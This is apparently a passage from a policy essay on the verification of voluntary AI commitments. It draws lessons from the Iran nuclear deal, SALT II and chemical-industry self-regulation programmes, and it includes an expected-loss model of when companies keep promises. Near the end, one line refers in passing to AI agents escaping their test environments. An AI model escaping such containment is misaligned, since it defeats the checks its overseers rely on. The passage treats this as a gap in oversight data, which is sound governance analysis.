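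Each government had told its public the part of the deal on advanced centrifuges that it liked. President Barack Obama said that Iran would not enrich uranium with them for ten years, while an Iranian lawmaker said that Iran would put gas into its IR-8 model as soon as the deal began. USIP's *Key Issues in Dispute on Nuke Deal* sets these statements side by side. The final text allowed Iran to test the centrifuges but not to accumulate the enriched uranium, so the two claims were largely compatible.

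The fact sheet was least reliable about procedure. Its sentence on suspicious sites suggests that inspectors could go wherever they liked. Under the final text, the IAEA must first ask Iran for an explanation, a step with no deadline. Iran and the IAEA then have 14 days to agree on access or an alternative. If they fail, the members of the joint commission have seven days to advise on a solution, by a vote of at least five of the eight, and Iran has three more days to comply.

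Under the Iran nuclear deal, sanctions could take 65 days to "snap back", or longer if the parties extended a stage. A complaint could spend 15 days at the joint commission, 15 with ministers or a three-member advisory board, five more at the commission and 30 at the UN Security Council. The old sanctions then returned unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief, so Iran's allies on the council could not block them with a veto. A non-binding AI commitment could use the same kind of default on a small scale. For example, a company could be dropped from a public list of compliant signatories unless its auditor confirmed its compliance every six months.

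Like the American fact sheet, the White House's December statement on the Accord is one party's account and contains more dates than the text everyone signed. In 2015, readers could expect to check the fact sheet against a final text due by 30 June. No such text is due after the December statement. Governments still publish agreements this way. In June 2026 Iran's president released his own copy of a new framework deal with Trump after a draft had leaked, according to Euronews' *Read the full text of the 14-point US-Iran deal* (2026).

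The United States did not consider the final 2015 agreement with Iran legally binding. Weybrecht (2015), in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, quoted a letter in which the State Department said that success would depend on verification and on the power to restore sanctions. Zarif maintained that the deal would be binding, according to the law review article *Binding Political Commitments*.

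In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within its nuclear limits. Iran passed the 300 kg limit in July 2019. The inspections had shown who was complying and when that changed, but they could not keep either government in the deal. Britain, France and Germany began the procedure for restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

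### SALT II, a treaty observed without ratification

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, lasted longer with even weaker legal standing. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, which it never ratified. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, announced in 1982 that the United States would not undercut existing arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

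The treaty limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, a limit that would fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. A lower limit of 1,320 covered launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, together with bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. The two governments exchanged figures for their forces at signing, with the United States declaring 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union 2,504.

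To meet SALT II's limit of 2,250 strategic nuclear delivery vehicles, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254. It did not make that cut, because the treaty never entered into force. Both governments did retire older weapons as they deployed new ones to stay within some of the treaty's ceilings. They therefore observed much of SALT II but did not fully comply with it.

#### Counting from space

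Neither side allowed inspectors onto its territory. Each relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which the treaty calls "national technical means". Satellite photographs could show missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, but not how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

The negotiators solved this with a counting rule. If either country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. The rule sometimes overcounted, but both sides could apply it using photographs and records of test flights.

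The treaty also banned interfering with the other side's satellites and deliberately concealing activities in ways that impeded verification. An AI agreement could include similar rules, such as a promise not to disguise training runs or disable logs.

#### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments took their complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had created in 1972 to handle questions about earlier agreements. Its delegations met at least twice a year in Geneva and kept their discussions confidential. The commission had no independent judge, so it could settle a dispute only if both sides agreed.

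The US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission worked fairly well in the 1970s. The Americans asked about new Soviet silos that looked like missile launchers, and later evidence supported the Soviet explanation that they were command posts. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid American silos from satellites during construction, and the Americans eventually changed the shelters. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers, and it finished within months. The commission let each government raise a suspicion without publicly accusing the other of cheating, and the Accord has no equivalent body.

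The commission was much less successful in the 1980s. Reagan began reporting Soviet violations to Congress in 1984, and two of the main disputes concerned SALT II. One was over coded radio signals Soviet missiles sent during test flights. The treaty allowed coding except where it impeded verification, so each side could interpret the exception as it liked.

The other dispute concerned a new Soviet missile, the SS-25. The treaty allowed each country one new type of land-based missile, and the Soviet Union had already declared a different missile as its new type. It called the SS-25 a modernised version of the older SS-13. The treaty allowed a modernised missile to differ from the old one by no more than 5% in features such as length and throw-weight, the load it can carry towards a target. The two governments disagreed about whether the SS-25 met this limit because they disagreed about the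 SS-13's throw-weight. An AI agreement that limited changes to a model would face the same problem if nobody had recorded how the original performed.

In May 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations and announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on SALT II. That November the US Air Force deployed its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles, which put the country over the treaty's ceiling of 1,320. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had ratified it.

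The United States and the Soviet Union kept to most of SALT II's numerical limits for about seven years, largely because the limits served both sides. For example, the treaty allowed no more than ten warheads on the largest Soviet missile, which American planners feared could carry many more. If the United States had broken the treaty early, the Soviet Union would have been free to add them. SALT II is therefore good evidence that unratified limits can last while both sides benefit, but weak evidence that they would restrain a party with a strong reason to leave.

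### Voluntary programmes in the chemical industry

A gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Public trust in chemical companies collapsed, and at the end of the decade their American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, accident prevention and other subjects. They assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

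Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal emissions records from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies, most of them outside the programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. This let them compare members with non-members even though members tended to be larger.

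"Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program" (King and Lenox, 2000) found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster. Members' relative environmental performance improved more slowly than that of non-members.

The main weakness of any such comparison is that the companies chose whether to join. King and Lenox found that companies with higher emissions for their industry were more likely to join. They might have joined because they expected trouble cutting pollution, in which case they would have improved slowly even without the programme. In other programmes, the cleanest companies may join first, and the programme then gets credit for habits they already had.

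Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the two effects in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They predicted each company's membership partly from the characteristics of other companies in its industry before the programme began. Those characteristics should not directly affect the company's own emissions. Using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The estimate depends on how well their method removes self-selection, but it is in the same direction as the earlier study's result.

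The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they followed nearly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2010 and estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its workers, while much of the damage from pollution falls on other people. AI companies may likewise put more effort into promises that protect their own business, such as guarding model weights, than into those that mainly protect other people.

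#### Outside certification

In the 2000s the association began requiring its members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors. The accident study covers several years under this rule, but it gives only one average for the whole period, so it can't show how much certification contributed.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash provide more direct evidence in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), a study of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits but not publication of the results. Among more than 3,000 American facilities, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after Potoski and Prakash adjusted for each facility's past pollution, past compliance and choice to join.

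This is encouraging for the Accord, whose auditors also do not have to publish anything. But the ISO auditors worked to a common written standard, and the Accord's auditors do not yet have one.

#### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. It wanted a 33% cut from 1988 levels by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and total emissions reached the 50% target a year early.

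Some of that success came before the programme began. The baseline was three years earlier, so reductions from 1988 to 1990 counted towards the target. Emissions also fell at companies that never joined. A government could therefore have correctly announced that "the industry met its goal" without knowing whether the programme had achieved anything.

Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon compared participants with non-participants in a sample of 123 chemical companies (*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, 1999). After allowing for differences between the two groups, they estimated that the programme had reduced releases of the target chemicals by 28% between 1991 and 1993.

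Gamper-Rabindran reached a less favourable conclusion in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (2006). When she excluded two of the 17 chemicals, both ozone-depleting substances that companies were already legally required to phase out, participation no longer appeared to reduce emissions in the chemical industry. Researchers who assess voluntary AI commitments will have to make the same correction, since a company that publishes a safety framework in 2026 may be doing so because of California law rather than the Seoul commitments.

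In a 2008 study of the programme, Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam suggested another possible motive for joining. Participants reduced pollution, but they also received fewer government inspections afterwards. Fewer inspections may be a fair reward for good conduct, but they also make it less likely that anyone will notice if that conduct gets worse.

### When keeping a promise pays

A condition like the earlier one for disclosing incidents helps explain these cases. Let *g* be what a company gains by breaking a promise, *p* the chance that someone proves the breach, and *L* the loss that proof would bring. Breaking the promise is worth *g* − *p* × *L* on average, so a company that cares only about money keeps its promise when

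*p* × *L* ≥ *g*

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping an audit and launching early. If there is a 20% chance of proving that it skipped the audit, its loss if caught must be at least $50 million ÷ 0.2 = $250 million to deter it. The required loss falls quickly as proof becomes more likely.

| Chance of proven breach | Loss needed to outweigh a gain of $50 million |
| --- | --- |
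| 5% | $1 billion |
| 20% | $250 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 100% | $50 million |

Proving a breach depends on the wording as well as the evidence. The 20% might combine a 40% chance that the facts come out with a 50% chance that the text is clear enough for them to establish a breach. If the parties rewrote the text so that the facts would always settle the question, *p* would double to 40% and the necessary loss would halve to $125 million. Redrafting a clause is much easier than adding another $125 million to the loss.

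Wrongful findings weaken the incentive to comply. If a company that keeps its promise still has a chance *q* of being found in breach, it expects to lose *q* × *L* anyway, so the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *L* ≥ *g*. With *q* at 5%, the loss in the example has to reach about $333 million.

In Responsible Care's early years, members assessed themselves and faced no expulsion, so both *p* and *L* were close to zero. Under the interim deal with Iran, daily access raised *p*, and Iran stood to lose a definite amount, the instalments not yet paid. Without the payment on the last day, *L* would have shrunk towards the end, just when Iran could have gained from moving early. SALT II shows that a promise can survive when *g* is small.

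An AI developer's gain from skipping the audit, *g*, may be large and may change suddenly. If a rival is about to launch, *g* might rise from $50 million to $200 million. At a 20% chance of proof, the loss needed to outweigh it would then rise to $1 billion. Nobody outside the company knows these figures, so the condition is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting what a company will do.

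Companies also do not behave exactly as the formula assumes. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law (*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, 2010). Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, as the formula predicts, but also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through, so regulators had the most reason to check them.

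### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors in Iran weighed uranium and counted centrifuges, and the United States counted missile silos by satellite. Model weights are harder to track because someone can copy them in hours and move the copy to another country, leaving the original unchanged. Chips are easier to count, and compute accounting starts with them, but the same chip can train a model and serve customers on the same day. Many AI commitments also concern quality, such as whether controls are "robust". The SALT II disputes over coding and throw-weight suggest that even two governments with large intelligence services struggle to settle such questions.

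The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal forces, and each could answer a violation by building more weapons. There is no such balance between an AI company and the government it makes a promise to. The government can punish the company in ways unrelated to the promise, and the public, which bears much of the risk, has nothing to withhold. The Accord's six signatories also compete with companies that never signed, while no third country could have overtaken both superpowers in the 1980s.

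By 2013, the IAEA had decades of experience, trained inspectors and a binding safeguards agreement that required Iran to give access to its declared nuclear sites. That year's interim deal added voluntary measures to this existing legal inspection system. AI has no such inspectorate. CAISI and UK AISI can test a model if its developer agrees, but neither can send staff into a data centre to find out what else is running there.

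Researchers could assess the chemical programmes because American law requires plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions. The plants supply the figures themselves, so the data contain errors, but members and non-members follow the same reporting rules. No comparable public record covers how often AI agents escape their test environments or how many staff can reach model weights. Even with such a record, six signatories would be far too few for the statistical methods that worked on thousands of chemical plants.
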